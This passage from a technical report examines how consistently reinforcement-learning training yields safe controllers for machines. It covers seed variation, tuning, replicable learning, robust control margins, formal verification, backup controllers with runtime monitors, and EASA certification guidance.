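If the weights for one motor have length 0.5 and the features have length 50, the weighted sum can reach 25, where the slope of tanh is practically zero. Scaling the features to length 1 limits the sum to 0.5, where the slope is still 0.79. The network can then produce strong commands only if training increases the weights of the last layer.

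This remedy was compared with other common ones on five tasks, with ten seeds for each. The standard deviations in the table measure the spread between runs.

| Change to the training method | Average return | Average standard deviation | Standard deviation on the walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 405 | 181 | 350 |
| Scale features in the policy network | 478 | 84 | 8 |
| Scale features in policy and critic | 568 | 92 | 7 |
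| Penalise large outputs | 468 | 100 | 15 |
| Limit the outputs directly | 438 | 85 | 17 |
| Spectral normalisation (limits how strongly a layer can amplify its input) | 279 | 105 | 128 |
| Cap the size of each update's gradient | 351 | 188 | 425 |
| Start with smaller weights in the last layer | 279 | 199 | 444 |

The remedies that keep the outputs small almost eliminated the spread on the walker, which supports the explanation. Capping the gradients did not help, as expected if the gradients are too small. Spectral normalisation reduced the average spread but also cut the average return by almost a third, so part of its consistency came from worse policies. Limiting the outputs directly also gave a small spread, but reduced the return on the acrobot from 122 to 13.

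Bjorck and colleagues then combined the feature scaling with the penalty and some extra training of the image-processing layers, which removed one kind of failure but left others. Over 40 seeds, the standard deviation of the walker's return fell from 350 to 6, and its average rose from 769 to 964. On a task in which a robot finger turns an object, the standard deviation fell only from 221 to 183.

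On the wider set of 21 tasks, four of the five with the largest remaining spread rarely gave any reward. The algorithm trains two critics and uses the lower of their predictions, to avoid overestimating how good an action is. When rewards are rare, using the lower prediction may hide the few signs of success. Using the average of the two predictions to train the critics, and the lower one only to train the policy, improved results on these tasks. Together with more image training, this change brought the total reduction in standard deviation to the factor of more than three described earlier.

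Sixteen of the 21 tasks were not used to develop the first combination, so they are a fairer test than the original five. The combination still reduced the average spread by more than half. Results got worse on two tasks, a running cheetah and a walking four-legged robot. These results cover only one algorithm on one set of tasks, and Bjorck and colleagues expected the right remedy to depend on the algorithm.

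In 2026 Tanaka and Mahmood tested that expectation. They added the feature scaling to PPO and SAC, along with layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside every layer. They compared both the median return and the spread, to detect whether runs had become more alike only by getting worse. PPO's results generally improved, with a narrower spread, higher returns or both. SAC's spread mostly stayed the same or grew.

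They did not identify the reason for the difference. SAC gives the policy a bonus for varying its actions, which may already keep many runs from getting stuck at full strength. They also kept each algorithm's default settings, so SAC might benefit after retuning.

Changing the whole algorithm had a larger effect. Of the four continuous-control algorithms that Tanaka and Mahmood compared, TD-MPC varied least. In the last 100,000 steps of training, the gap between its 5th- and 95th-percentile runs averaged 10.5 per cent of the possible score, compared with 33 per cent for PPO. Over all 48 tasks in the suite, TD-MPC's 5th-percentile run scored 34 per cent on average and PPO's median run scored 29 per cent, although PPO had 20 times as much experience.

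A gap of 10.5 per cent is still twice their rule of thumb, and TD-MPC failed on many tasks. TD-MPC and PPO also differ in so many ways that the comparison cannot show which part of TD-MPC makes it more consistent. Higher scores alone do not explain it, since on five Atari games Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, had a median score more than twice DQN's, but its runs varied almost as much.

### One setting for every task

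Some newer algorithms are designed to work on many tasks without retuning. A 2025 paper in *Nature* reports results for DreamerV3, which trains its policy inside a learned model of the environment, on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues, 2025) presents REPPO, an algorithm that collects experience as PPO does but computes its updates in a less noisy way.

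Recht's earlier example, with action u = ϑ + ω and cost ‖u‖², shows the difference. With a hundred-dimensional action and σ = 0.1, the kind of estimate that PPO uses was about a hundred times as long as the true gradient. If the program knows how the cost depends on the action, it can instead take the slope at the action it tried:

g = 2u = 2ϑ + 2ω.

This estimate also equals the true gradient 2ϑ on average, but its error is only 2ω, which has a length of about 2σ√d = 2. A single trial is therefore about as accurate as 10,000 trials with the other estimate.

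No formula gives a walking robot's return as a function of its actions, so REPPO trains a critic to predict the return and uses the critic's slope to update the policy. This replaces random errors, which average out over many updates, with the critic's errors, which can push the policy in the wrong direction every time. The critic is reliable only for actions similar to those the current policy takes, so REPPO limits how far the policy can change in one update. It also requires a minimum amount of randomness in the actions, because without it even a slight change would exceed the limit and learning would stop.

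The program adjusts the strength of both constraints during training, because at a fixed strength they would have less and less effect as the returns grew. Adjusting them automatically removes some manual tuning, although someone still has to choose the two limits.

Voelcker and colleagues trained REPPO on 31 simulated walking and handling tasks with one set of hyperparameters and 20 seeds per task. They counted a run as reliable if it rose above 90 per cent of a reference score and never fell below that level again. About four in five runs met this standard by the end of training, roughly 40 percentage points more than with PPO. When they replaced REPPO's update rule with PPO's and kept the other parts, it performed slightly worse than ordinary PPO. The improvement therefore depends on REPPO's less noisy updates and not only on its constraints and network changes.

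One run in five still failed this test. The shares combine runs from many tasks, so an engineer cannot tell whether every task has some bad seeds or a few tasks have almost only bad seeds. On the handling tasks, the confidence intervals for the average success rate were very wide, and REPPO's advantage was clearest in the median and the interquartile mean, which give little or no weight to the worst runs. REPPO's developers ran these tests themselves, though they retuned PPO to make the comparison fairer.

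An independent comparison suggests that an algorithm can need less adjustment between tasks and still depend more on the seed. TD-MPC2 is a successor to TD-MPC that its developers designed to be more robust across tasks. Tanaka and Mahmood ran each algorithm a hundred times per task with the developers' own code and settings. The average scores were nearly equal, at 40 and 39 per cent, but TD-MPC2's runs varied more, with a gap of 18 per cent between the 5th and 95th percentiles, compared with 12 per cent for TD-MPC.

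A fixed hyperparameter setting is useful to a team for which tuning on its own machine is impractical. However, developers usually choose the setting after seeing results on at least some of the test tasks, and success on 31 other tasks does not guarantee success on a new machine. The team still has to count failures on a good simulation of its own machine.

### Making the tuner part of the method

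When no default setting works well enough, a program can search for a better one. Eimer and colleagues swept the settings of PPO, SAC and DQN and found some reasons to expect such searches to work. Average performance changed fairly smoothly as a setting moved away from its best value. Runs also tended to vary most at middling settings and less at the best ones, so good tuning can reduce run-to-run variation as well as raise the average.

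Some of the best individual runs came from unstable settings whose typical result was poor, so a tuner that runs each setting only once may pick those settings. This probably contributed to the failure described earlier, in which settings tuned for PPO on the acrobot did more than four times worse on new seeds. The tuner, DEHB, tries many settings in short training runs and continues only with the most promising, while random search tries settings without using earlier results. An obvious remedy is to average several seeds for each setting, and the table shows the results when Eimer and colleagues did this. Lower scores are better.

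| Seeds per setting | DEHB, in tuning | DEHB, new seeds | Random search, in tuning | Random search, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 341 | 78 | 137 |
| 3 | 76 | 381 | 88 | 99 |
| 5 | 79 | 465 | 89 | 117 |
| 10 | 156 | 465 | 108 | 100 |

More seeds helped random search but not DEHB. On a pendulum task with SAC, the settings found by both tuners did slightly better on new seeds when tuning used three seeds per setting instead of one, but much worse when it used five. Each number comes from only a few tuning runs, so the exact pattern may be partly due to chance. Still, averaging over a handful of seeds does not guarantee settings that work on new ones.

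The ranking of the tuners also depended on the task. On three simulated bodies, including a humanoid, and with a larger budget, DEHB found settings that beat the published ones on new seeds, while random search overfitted to its tuning seeds. Eimer and colleagues therefore recommend a procedure rather than a particular tuner. They advise researchers to fix the tuning seeds, the test seeds, the range of settings and the budget in advance, run the tuner, and report only the results on the test seeds.

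In *Quantity vs. Quality*, Hertel, Baldi and Gillen (2020) tested how a tuner should spend its budget when results are noisy. They gave several tuners 100 training runs each to find settings for PPO. A tuner could try 100 settings once, about 33 three times, or 20 five times. They then trained the chosen setting with 20 new seeds and repeated the whole process 40 times on a task where a cart balances a pole.

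Random search reached an average return of 139 with one run per setting, 123 with three and 106 with five. The repeats made each score more accurate but left too few settings to choose from. The best result, 158, came from a form of Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to all the results so far and uses it to choose the next setting. If one setting scores far better than its neighbours, the model treats part of that score as luck. This method also came first on a pendulum task, where stopping weak runs early did worse on average than plain random search.

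These tuners all optimised for a high average return. Eimer and colleagues note that the target could instead be an indicator of failure, which would suit safety better. That makes the search harder, because each run then shows only whether it failed. A tuner needs dozens of runs of each setting to distinguish one that fails in 2 per cent of runs from one that fails in 10 per cent.

A team that tunes once and then keeps the settings doesn't have to test the tuner, and 59 successful runs with new seeds support the usual claim about the failure share. If the team will retune every time it retrains, the tuner is part of the training method and adds its own variation. DEHB, for example, averaged 341 on the acrobot with a standard deviation of 183 between tuning runs, as some searches found good settings and others found nearly useless ones. Testing the whole procedure with a budget of 64 runs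 per search would take 59 searches and 59 final runs, or 3,835 training runs in total.

### Learning the same policy twice

The methods described so far reduce variation in practice but guarantee nothing. Replicable learning starts from a guarantee. Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2023), in *Replicable Reinforcement Learning*, adapted a definition that Impagliazzo and colleagues had proposed a year earlier for learning from samples. Suppose an algorithm A runs twice on the same task, with fresh data S₁ and S₂ but the same internal random choices r. The algorithm is ρ-replicable if

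Pr[A(S₁; r) = A(S₂; r)] ≥ 1 - ρ.

With ρ = 0.05, the two runs return exactly the same policy at least 95 per cent of the time. *Replicability in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the shared random choices can come from a common seed in practice.

This is closer to the test on Lynnerup and colleagues' industrial arm, where some runs diverged even with the same seed, than to run-to-run variation, where the seed changes.

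Rounding can remove the effect of small differences in the data, but ordinary rounding is not enough. Suppose an algorithm estimates the probability that a certain push brings the pendulum upright, and the true value is 0.65. If one run estimates 0.648 and the other 0.652, rounding to the nearest tenth gives 0.6 and 0.7. More data does not help, because the true value lies exactly on the rounding boundary and the two estimates will fall on opposite sides about half the time.

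The solution is to shift the grid of rounded values by a random amount that both runs share. The boundaries are still 0.1 apart, but their positions no longer depend on the task. The chance that one falls between 0.648 and 0.652 is 0.004 / 0.1, or 4 per cent. In the other 96 per cent of cases, both runs round to the same number and continue from it.

Eaton and colleagues apply this rounding throughout phased value iteration. In each phase, the algorithm samples what happens after every action in every state, estimates the value of each action and rounds the estimate. If all the rounded values match in the two runs, both begin the next phase with the same numbers, so small differences cannot build up. After the last phase, both runs then choose the same best action in every state.

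That version assumes that the algorithm can sample any state at will. A second version has to explore, and it treats an action as known after a threshold number of visits. If the threshold is fixed, one run might just reach it while the other just misses it. Eaton and colleagues therefore draw the threshold at random from a range and share it between the runs, for the same reason that they shift the grid.

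Agreement requires much more data. In the rounding example, halving the chance of disagreement means halving the distance between the two estimates, which takes four times as many samples. The algorithm also has to make a large number of estimates agree at once. For phased value iteration, the guarantee may require more samples than the ordinary algorithm by a factor of up to about

(number of states × number of actions)² / ρ²,

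apart from constants and logarithms. If an engineer divides the pendulum's angle and speed into 100 intervals each and allows five motor commands, there are 50,000 combinations of state and action. With ρ = 0.1, the factor is about 250 billion. For the version that explores, the leading term in the bound grows with the seventh power of the number of states, so doubling that number multiplies it by 128.

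These are upper bounds, and Eaton and colleagues needed far fewer samples in experiments on a small grid world. They acknowledge that the algorithms are not ready for real-world problems. Both algorithms require a finite and fairly small number of states, which excludes most robots.

*Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the idea to tasks whose rewards and dynamics are linear in a set of known features, so the algorithm does not have to treat every state separately. This is a step towards continuous control, but the neural networks in PPO and SAC do not satisfy the linearity assumption. Hussing and colleagues (2026) measured behavioural consistency, a looser requirement that applies to neural networks but has no comparable guarantee.

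Replicability would let an assessor repeat the training on fresh data and check that it gives the policy the developer submitted. If it does, every test of the original also applies to the copy. But the guarantee covers only runs on the same task. After an engineer replaces a worn motor, for example, the data comes from a different machine, and retraining may produce a different policy.

A replicable algorithm can still produce a bad policy. For example, an algorithm that ignores its data and always switches the motor off is perfectly replicable. Eaton and colleagues exclude such cases by also proving that the return is almost certainly within a small margin ε of the best possible. This second guarantee holds whatever the internal random choices are, so it limits how much a bad seed can reduce the return. However, it covers only the average return. If returns range from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.02,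 the value in their experiment, a policy that fails completely in 2 per cent of episodes can satisfy the guarantee, and every training run could produce that same policy.

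## Robust design, verification and backup controllers

Whichever training method engineers use, they have to find out how the trained policy affects the machine. Control engineers have calculated this for decades for controllers simpler than neural networks. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, describe robust control theory as the study of how noise, disturbances and other uncertainty affect a system's performance.

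When a person balances a stick with most of its weight at the top, a small tilt grows roughly as e^(t√(g/l)) until the person corrects it, where l is the stick's length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. In the 0.2 seconds a person might need to react, the tilt of a one-metre stick grows by a factor of 1.9 and that of a ten-centimetre stick by a factor of 7. Any controller with the same delay faces the same growth, whether it was designed by hand or learned.

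### Gain and phase margins

A stability margin is the amount by which something in the control loop can change before the loop becomes unstable. The gain margin applies to the strength of the controller's actions. Take the system from the two-gain example, next x = 1.2x + u with u = -kx, and suppose that the motor delivers m times the force it should. Then

next x = (1.2 - mk)x,

and the loop is stable while mk lies between 0.2 and 2.2. With k = 0.25, m can fall to 0.8 or rise to 8.8. With k = 0.70, it can fall to 0.29 or rise to 3.1. An engineer who expects the motor to lose up to 30 per cent of its force can reject the first controller without running a single test.

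The phase margin is the extra lag that a control loop tolerates. Lag matters because a controller damps a swing by pushing against it, and a push that arrives half a cycle late makes the swing larger. The margin is measured in degrees of a cycle, at the frequency where a signal returns from one trip around the loop with its size unchanged. A margin of 60 degrees, or a sixth of a cycle, allows 0.17 seconds of extra delay if that frequency is one cycle per second, but less than 2 milliseconds if it is 100 cycles per second.

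LQR controllers have guaranteed stability margins if they act continuously and measure every state variable. Under standard assumptions, the system stays stable if the gain falls to anything above half its intended value, if it rises without limit, or if the phase lags by up to 60 degrees. These margins hold for every linear system and every choice of weights in the LQR objective. A controller that acts in discrete time steps has smaller margins.

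Real machines rarely measure everything their controllers need. A pendulum may have a sensor for its angle but none for its speed, so the controller has to estimate the speed from noisy angle readings and a model. The standard estimator is the Kalman filter, and its combination with LQR is called LQG, after the Gaussian noise it assumes. Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that LQG has no guaranteed margin of stability against errors in the model.

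Doyle proved this with a system that has two state variables, one measurement and one input. Let q be the weight that the designer puts on deviations of the state and σ the strength of the disturbance that the designer assumes, and define f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ). If the motor's true gain is m times the expected one, the loop can be stable only if

1 - (d + f - 4) / (2df) < m < 1 + 1 / (df).

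With q = σ = 60, both d and f are 10, so the system is stable only if m lies between 0.92 and 1.01. A motor 2 per cent stronger than specified makes it unstable. The upper limit approaches 1 as q and σ increase, although engineers had often raised these values to try to make designs less sensitive.

The example is unusual because one disturbance drives both state variables. If the designer assumes that the disturbance enters only through the motor, a very large σ restores almost the full LQR margins for the same machine. The theorem therefore means that optimisation alone doesn't guarantee any stability margin, not that most LQG controllers are close to failure. Doyle concluded that designers have to check the margins of each design.

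### Controllers that fail when their own numbers change

A controller's parameters can also differ from the design, for example because a cheap processor rounds them. *Balancing a Stick with Eyes Shut* (2023) calls a control system fragile if small changes to the controller's parameters make it perform poorly, and tests for this by changing all the coefficients at random, 1,000 times. Engineers can run the same test on a frozen neural policy. Rahn and colleagues ran a test of this kind by applying single updates to trained walkers, and many of the walkers failed it.

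Mathematically optimal controllers can also be fragile. Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997), in *ROBUST, FRAGILE, OR OPTIMAL*, gave examples from four standard design methods, some of them intended to give robustness, in which tiny changes to the controller's coefficients would destabilise the system. One example, a published controller for a magnetic suspension, tolerated a change of about 10⁻¹³ per cent by their measure.

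Ten years later, Moreira and Basilio's *Fragility problem revisited* showed that this number was misleading. The measure divides the size of the smallest harmful change by the size of the whole list of coefficients. In the suspension controller, the harmful change was an 80 per cent cut in one coefficient of about 1,500, but the largest coefficient was about 8 × 10¹⁷, so the ratio was tiny. Moreira and Basilio calculated that every coefficient could change by up to 6.58 per cent of its own size.

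Another of the controllers really was fragile, with a tolerance of only 0.0377 per cent. Correcting a calculation error in the published coefficients raised the tolerance only to 0.14 per cent. Moreira and Basilio blame the design criterion, which maximised how far the gain could rise without accounting for how far it could fall. The original controller stayed stable if its gain rose 3.5-fold but not if it fell by a tenth of a per cent. A criterion that covered gain increases, gain decreases and phase gave a simpler controller for the same machine that tolerated changes of 14.2 per cent. Reinforcement learning can go wrong in the same way if the return omits something important.

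Optimizing a controller for a single measure of performance can also make it fragile. *Maximizing the Closed Loop Asymptotic Decay Rate for the Two-Mass-Spring Control Problem* derives the controller that makes vibrations of two connected masses die out as fast as possible. In the solution, six decay rates all equal 0.7746. Rounding the controller's coefficients to five digits spreads the rates out and lowers the slowest to 0.6622, a 15 per cent drop. The rates come from the roots of a polynomial, and equal roots are very sensitive to small changes in the polynomial's coefficients. For instance, changing z⁶ = 0 to z⁶ = 0.000001 moves all six roots from zero to a distance of 0.1 from it.

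Controllers computed from recorded data have the same weakness. In *Fragility Analysis of Data-Driven Feedback Gains*, Li, Shakouri and Camlibel (2025) measure fragility by the largest distance the gain can move in any direction without making the system unstable. In the example with growth of 1.2, stable gains lie between 0.2 and 2.2, so a gain of 0.25 is 0.05 from the nearest limit and a gain of 0.70 is 0.5 from it. The least fragile gain is the midpoint, 1.2, but it requires strong pushes.

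If noisy data show only that the growth factor is between 1.1 and 1.3, the gain has to work for every value in that range. The stable range for the gain shrinks to between 0.3 and 2.1, so 0.25 is no longer acceptable. For machines with several inputs and outputs, the exact distance is hard to compute, so Li and colleagues calculate a distance that is certainly safe by solving an optimisation problem that standard software handles reliably. They can also search for the least fragile gain.

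This distance also indicates how much run-to-run variation a linear controller can tolerate. In the example system, all gains between 0.65 and 0.75 are stabilising, but half of the equally wide range from 0.15 to 0.25 is unstable. Engineers can therefore make training more dependable by reducing the spread of gains across runs or aiming for gains further from the edge of the stable range.

### Designing for every model that fits the data

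An engineer who knows how wrong a learned model might be can design a controller that works for all the possibilities. Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, work this out for a linear system with unknown matrices A and B:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + noise.

They run short experiments with random inputs and estimate A and B by least squares. They then calculate bounds ε_A and ε_B on the estimation errors. One way is the bootstrap, which simulates the estimated system many times, estimates A and B again from each simulation, and records how far the new estimates are from the original ones. In their experiment, these bounds were typically about twice the true errors. Finally, they look for the controller with the lowest worst-case cost over all systems within the bounds. That problem is too hard to solve exactly, so they minimise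 an upper bound on that cost.

They prove that the result costs more than the best possible controller K by at most a share of

5 (ε_A + ε_B ‖K‖) S,

where S measures how strongly the controlled system can amplify disturbances. The guarantee applies if (ε_A + ε_B ‖K‖) S is at most 1/5.

For a system with one state variable, S is 1 / (1 - multiplier) when the multiplier per step is positive. If the growth factor is 1.2, the optimal gain is 0.70 and both error bounds are 0.01, then the multiplier is 0.5, S is 2, and the extra cost is at most 17 per cent. A heavier penalty on control effort can lower the optimal gain to 0.37, which raises the multiplier to 0.83, S to nearly 6, and the limit on the extra cost to about 40 per cent. A system that operates close to instability therefore needs a more accurate model. The error bounds shrink with the square root of the number of experiments, so halving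 them takes four times as many.

### The data centre with three heat sources

Recht and Dean and colleagues both tested this approach on the idealised data centre described earlier. Without the noise, its temperatures follow

next x₁ = 1.01x₁ + 0.01x₂ + u₁

next x₂ = 0.01x₁ + 1.01x₂ + 0.01x₃ + u₂

next x₃ = 0.01x₂ + 1.01x₃ + u₃.

The optimal controller minimizes the sum of the squared temperature deviations and 1,000 times the squared cooling efforts. This penalizes cooling so heavily that the controller cools little more than it has to.

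The fastest-growing pattern, in which all three sources warm up together, has a growth factor of 1.024. Suppose this factor is estimated from the data as 0.99. The optimal gain for that estimate is about 0.023, and with this gain the true pattern still grows by a factor of 1.0014 per step. The temperatures then double about every 500 steps, which is too slow for a short test to reveal.

Dean and colleagues repeated the estimation 100 times, changing only the random data. With 60 experiments of six steps each, the method that treated its estimate as exact produced a stabilising controller in roughly 80 repetitions. Its failure rate of about 20 per cent is not far below the 30 per cent that Tanaka and Mahmood found for PPO on the pendulum, although this method uses no neural network and no trial-and-error exploration.

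The robust design stabilises the true system whenever the error bounds are correct and the program finds a solution. If the bounds are too wide, the program has no solution and the engineers know to collect more data, a warning they would not get from the method that treats its estimate as exact.

The methods without a model performed far worse than those that used one, even though Recht gave them about ten times as much data. Least-squares policy iteration, which estimates the long-run cost of each action, had been almost optimal when pushing a unit mass to a target, but it did worse than random search on the data centre. Recht suggests this is because it needs both careful tuning of the discount factor and a stabilising controller at every stage of learning.

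When controllers that trusted the estimate stabilised the system, they often had lower control costs than the robust ones. Dean and colleagues recovered much of the difference by keeping the stability requirement but no longer minimising the worst-case limit, which cut the excess cost nearly tenfold. They have no proof of how much data that version needs. Recht concedes that trusting the estimate seems to work quite well in industry, and says that explaining when it is safe is an open problem.

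### Where these calculations stop working

The guarantees rely on linear dynamics and measurements of the full state. Many machines are nearly linear close to their normal operating point. For a pendulum, gravity's pull is proportional to the sine of the angle from upright, while a linear model uses the angle itself. The difference is 0.5 per cent at 10 degrees and about 5 per cent at 30 degrees, which a robust design could treat as model error, but it reaches 57 per cent at 90 degrees. A robust linear controller can therefore balance the pendulum, but engineers need another method to swing it up. Dean and colleagues left nonlinear control to future work.

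Contact is harder, because the forces on a legged robot's foot change abruptly when it touches the ground. Data from a foot one millimetre above the floor contain no information about the force one millimetre lower, so no error bound based on such data would apply to the landing. One practical response is to plan a short way ahead with the model, carry out only the first action, and plan again from the new measurement. Recht cites a simulated humanoid that this method kept upright even with a poor model, but the result is experimental and comes with no guarantee.

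A controller that relies on cameras must estimate the system's state from images because it cannot observe the full state directly. Recht writes that moving from full to partial observation makes control exponentially more difficult. To apply the method of Dean and colleagues to images, engineers would first need a bound on the error in the estimated position in any lighting and against any background, and they have no model from which to calculate one. Engineers therefore lack the best-understood tools for camera-based tasks, where neural policies are most attractive.

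### Proving that a frozen policy is safe

Formal verification takes a policy as it is and tries to prove a statement about every state in some region, including states that no test visited. The earlier policy B, which applies u = -0.4x but never pushes harder than 0.4, can serve as an example. A neural network with two hidden units can represent it exactly:

u = -0.4 + max(0, 0.4 - 0.4x) - max(0, -0.4 - 0.4x).

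Each unit is either on or off, which divides the states into three ranges, and the policy is a straight line in each. From a distance x, the next distance is 0.8x if x is at most 1, and 1.2x - 0.4 if x is larger. In the second case, the ratio of the next distance to the current one is 1.2 - 0.4/x, which rises with x and reaches 0.99 at the edge of the region, where x is 1.9. The distance therefore shrinks by at least 1 per cent per step from every starting point within 1.9 of the target. This makes it a Lyapunov function, a quantity that provably falls at every step. For most machines, engineers have to find a less obvious one.

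Verification quickly gets harder as the network grows and the machine has more state variables. The InnoCube satellite's policy has 192 hidden units. If each can be on or off, there are up to 2¹⁹² combinations (about 6 × 10⁵⁷). Verification programs rule out most of them by calculating bounds for whole regions of states at once, but they may have to divide the states into small boxes to get tight enough bounds. With 100 intervals per variable, a pendulum with two state variables needs 10,000 boxes, and a machine with six needs a trillion. Up to 2025, most published proofs for a neural policy and its machine together covered networks with tens or hundreds of units and machines with no more than about a dozen state variables. Policies that control a robot from camera images use far larger networks.

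Policies from different seeds can differ in how easy they are to verify, even if they behave identically. Suppose that one training run produces u = -0.4x directly, where x is the distance. Another produces two hidden units that both copy x and an output of 2.6 times the first minus 3.0 times the second, which gives the same actions. A simple program tries to prove that any distance between 1.0 and 1.1 falls below 1.0 at the next step. For the first policy, it calculates a next distance between 0.76 and 0.92, which completes the proof. For the second, it treats the two units as independent and gets a range from 0.50 to 1.18, so the proof fails because the range extends above 1.0.

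The program can still verify the second policy by dividing the interval into three. But with six state variables, dividing every interval into three would produce 729 times as many boxes. A better program would recognise that both units carry the same number, although such relationships are harder to track through many layers. A failed proof is therefore not evidence that a policy is unsafe. Engineers can measure how often proofs fail across real seeds for their own method by counting the runs whose policies they can verify within a fixed computing time.

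Verification has an advantage over testing when a team chooses from many policies. If the team runs a short test on each of 50 policies, the best result is partly luck. But a proof that one of them is safe, if the verifier works correctly, is just as valid as if the team had trained only that policy. A method that yields a provable policy once in 50 runs therefore takes more compute, but the low success rate doesn't make it less safe.

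The proof covers only the model and the statement the engineers wrote down. If the distance actually grows by 25 per cent per step, the policy can recover only from distances below 1.6, and a start at 1.9 leads to 1.975 after one step. A proof about distance also does not cover the motor's temperature.

### How a backup controller works

Engineers who cannot verify a learned policy can pair it with a simpler, verified backup controller. This arrangement, known as a Simplex architecture or runtime assurance, needs a monitor, a switching rule and a set of states from which the backup controller can always recover.

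Suppose that no push in the example system can exceed 0.4, so no controller can recover from a distance beyond 2. The backup controller is the two-unit policy, whose proof covers distances up to 1.9. At every step, the computer does the following.

1. The monitor measures the distance x and reads the action u that the learned policy proposes.
2. It predicts the next distance from the target, 1.2x + u.
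3. If the prediction is within 1.9 in either direction, the motor carries out the proposed action.
4. If not, the motor carries out the backup controller's action instead.

The monitor has to check the predicted next distance because a rule that checked only the current distance could react too late. At x = 1.7 the system is still inside the region, but if the learned policy pushes the wrong way with a force of 0.1, the next distance is 2.14 and no controller can recover. The rule above rejects that action, and the backup controller brings the distance down to 1.64.

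If the system starts within 1.9, it stays there. At each step, either the monitor has checked that the proposed action keeps the system within that limit, or the backup controller takes over and provably keeps it there. This argument does not depend on the learned policy, so it holds for every seed, hyperparameter setting and version of the training code. It is the strongest reply to the claim that engineers must fix a fragile training method before using its policies.

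The region has to allow for disturbances. If gusts can add up to 0.05 to the distance at each step, the backup controller can guarantee only a region of 1.75, since 1.2 × 1.75 - 0.4 + 0.05 = 1.75. The monitor must also add 0.05 to each prediction.

Without a reliable model of the machine, engineers may have to use experience to choose the region where each plan must end. Recht describes a racing controller for small radio-controlled cars that required every short plan to end in a state from which the car had already driven successfully. After a few laps, it was faster than a human operator. Earlier success doesn't prove that the car will succeed again from the same state, particularly if its tyres have worn.

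An aircraft or a car at speed needs a backup controller that can bring it safely to a landing or a stop, because engineers can't simply switch off its learned policy as the operators of the InnoCube satellite can. Developing that backup controller may be most of the work.

### What an unreliable training method still costs

A backup controller can keep a bad policy safe without making it useful. Suppose that training produces the gain of 0.15, which makes the distance from the target grow by 5 per cent per step, and that the system starts at a distance of 0.5. The monitor accepts every action for 27 steps, while the distance grows to 1.87. The backup controller then intervenes, reduces the distance a little and hands control back, and the learned policy increases it again. From then on, the backup controller takes three or four steps for every one the learned policy takes, and the distance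 stays between about 1.8 and 1.9. The system stays in the safe region but never gets near the target, although the backup controller alone would have brought it there. With a gain of 0.25, the monitor would never have intervened.

Frequent switching can also wear out a motor or shake a machine. Engineers can reduce it by leaving the backup controller in charge until the distance falls below 0.5. In the example, the backup controller then runs for 15 steps and the learned policy for the next 31, and the cycle repeats. The controllers switch less often, but the system swings between about 0.4 and 1.9 for as long as it runs.

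A team comparing training runs should count how often the monitor switches to the backup controller, because either the policy or the monitor could be the reason there were no accidents. If 30 per cent of runs produce policies that depend on the backup controller most of the time, the team has to discard those policies or accept a machine that performs worse than it would without any learning.

A bad policy also makes errors in the monitor's model more dangerous. Suppose the distance grows by 25 per cent per step without control, but the monitor's model uses 20. The backup controller can then recover only from distances below 1.6, but the monitor uses a limit of 1.9. With a gain of 0.70 and a start at 0.5, the distance nearly halves at each step, and the error does no harm. With a gain of 0.15, the distance grows by 10 per cent per step and reaches 1.57 after 12 steps. The monitor predicts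 1.65 for the next step, which is within its limit, so it accepts the action. The true distance becomes 1.73, from which even a full push cannot bring the system back.

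## What safety standards ask of the training process

A developer who wants to fly a learned controller must convince an aviation authority that it is safe, and the authority decides which evidence counts. In October 2026, neither the European nor the American authority had a general rule requiring robust training for approval. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, it expects applicants to analyse how stable their learning algorithm is. But the paper is only guidance on what EASA is likely to expect, and it sets no limit on how much results may vary between training runs.

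### Repeatable, insensitive and safe

An authority could require developers to record the seed, settings and software so that someone else can repeat the training run. It could require evidence that other seeds and settings would also have produced a good policy. Or it could require evidence that the policy in the aircraft is safe. A developer can meet any one of these requirements without meeting the others, as the pendulum example shows.

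| Demand | Evidence for a pendulum controller | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training is repeatable | Seed 7 gives the same policy every time | Seed 8 gives a policy that fails |
| Training is insensitive | Nearly every seed and sensible setting gives a good policy | Every one of these policies fails on a weaker motor |
| The policy is safe | The policy from seed 7 passes tests or a proof covering its intended use | Retraining after a repair gives a bad policy |

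How much an authority needs to know about the training depends on how well it can check the policy. EASA (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI tools in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. Formal qualification, meaning evidence that the tool itself is dependable, may be unnecessary if someone fully and independently verifies the tool's output, but it is needed if safety work relies on unverified output. A training program is also a tool, and its output is a policy. Under a similar objective in Issue 02, applicants document how much they rely on the training environment and qualify it accordingly.

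### EASA's objectives for training

EASA's Issue 02 treats the learning algorithm and the trained model separately, which matches the distinction between a robust training method and a robust policy. Under Objective LM-11, "the applicant should provide an analysis on the stability of the learning ..." Under LM-12, the applicant should verify "the stability of the trained model" in all the conditions it is designed for, including when sensor noise disturbs its inputs. LM-13 covers adverse conditions such as snow and fog, inputs from outside the intended conditions, and inputs chosen to make the model fail.

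For LM-11, EASA suggests examining disturbances to the training data, such as replaced data points, added noise and wrong labels. It adds that applicants "may" also consider random initialisation, optimisation methods and hyperparameter tuning. An applicant could read this as permission to vary only the data and train with a single seed. Even for applicants who test many seeds, EASA sets no acceptable levels for stability metrics and leaves them to define and justify their own.

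The record-keeping demands are more specific. Before training, applicants should document the choice of algorithm, how the program sets the initial parameters, the hyperparameters, and the training hardware and software. Afterwards they should keep the training curves. An investigator could use these records to try to repeat the run, but they don't show how training would turn out with other seeds.

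EASA also asks for "evidence of the reproducibility of the model training process", a phrase that could mislead an applicant. In the everyday sense, a developer who trains three times with seed 7 and gets three identical files has reproduced the run. But the methods EASA suggests measure how much the model changes when the training data change, which is much closer to a test of insensitivity. One is the bootstrap, in which the developer draws new data sets of the same size from the original, with repeats allowed, then trains on each and compares the results. Each new set contains about 63 per cent of the original examples. If every repetition starts from the same initial weights, however, the bootstrap does not measure the effect of changing them, which was large in the driving experiments of Codevilla and colleagues.

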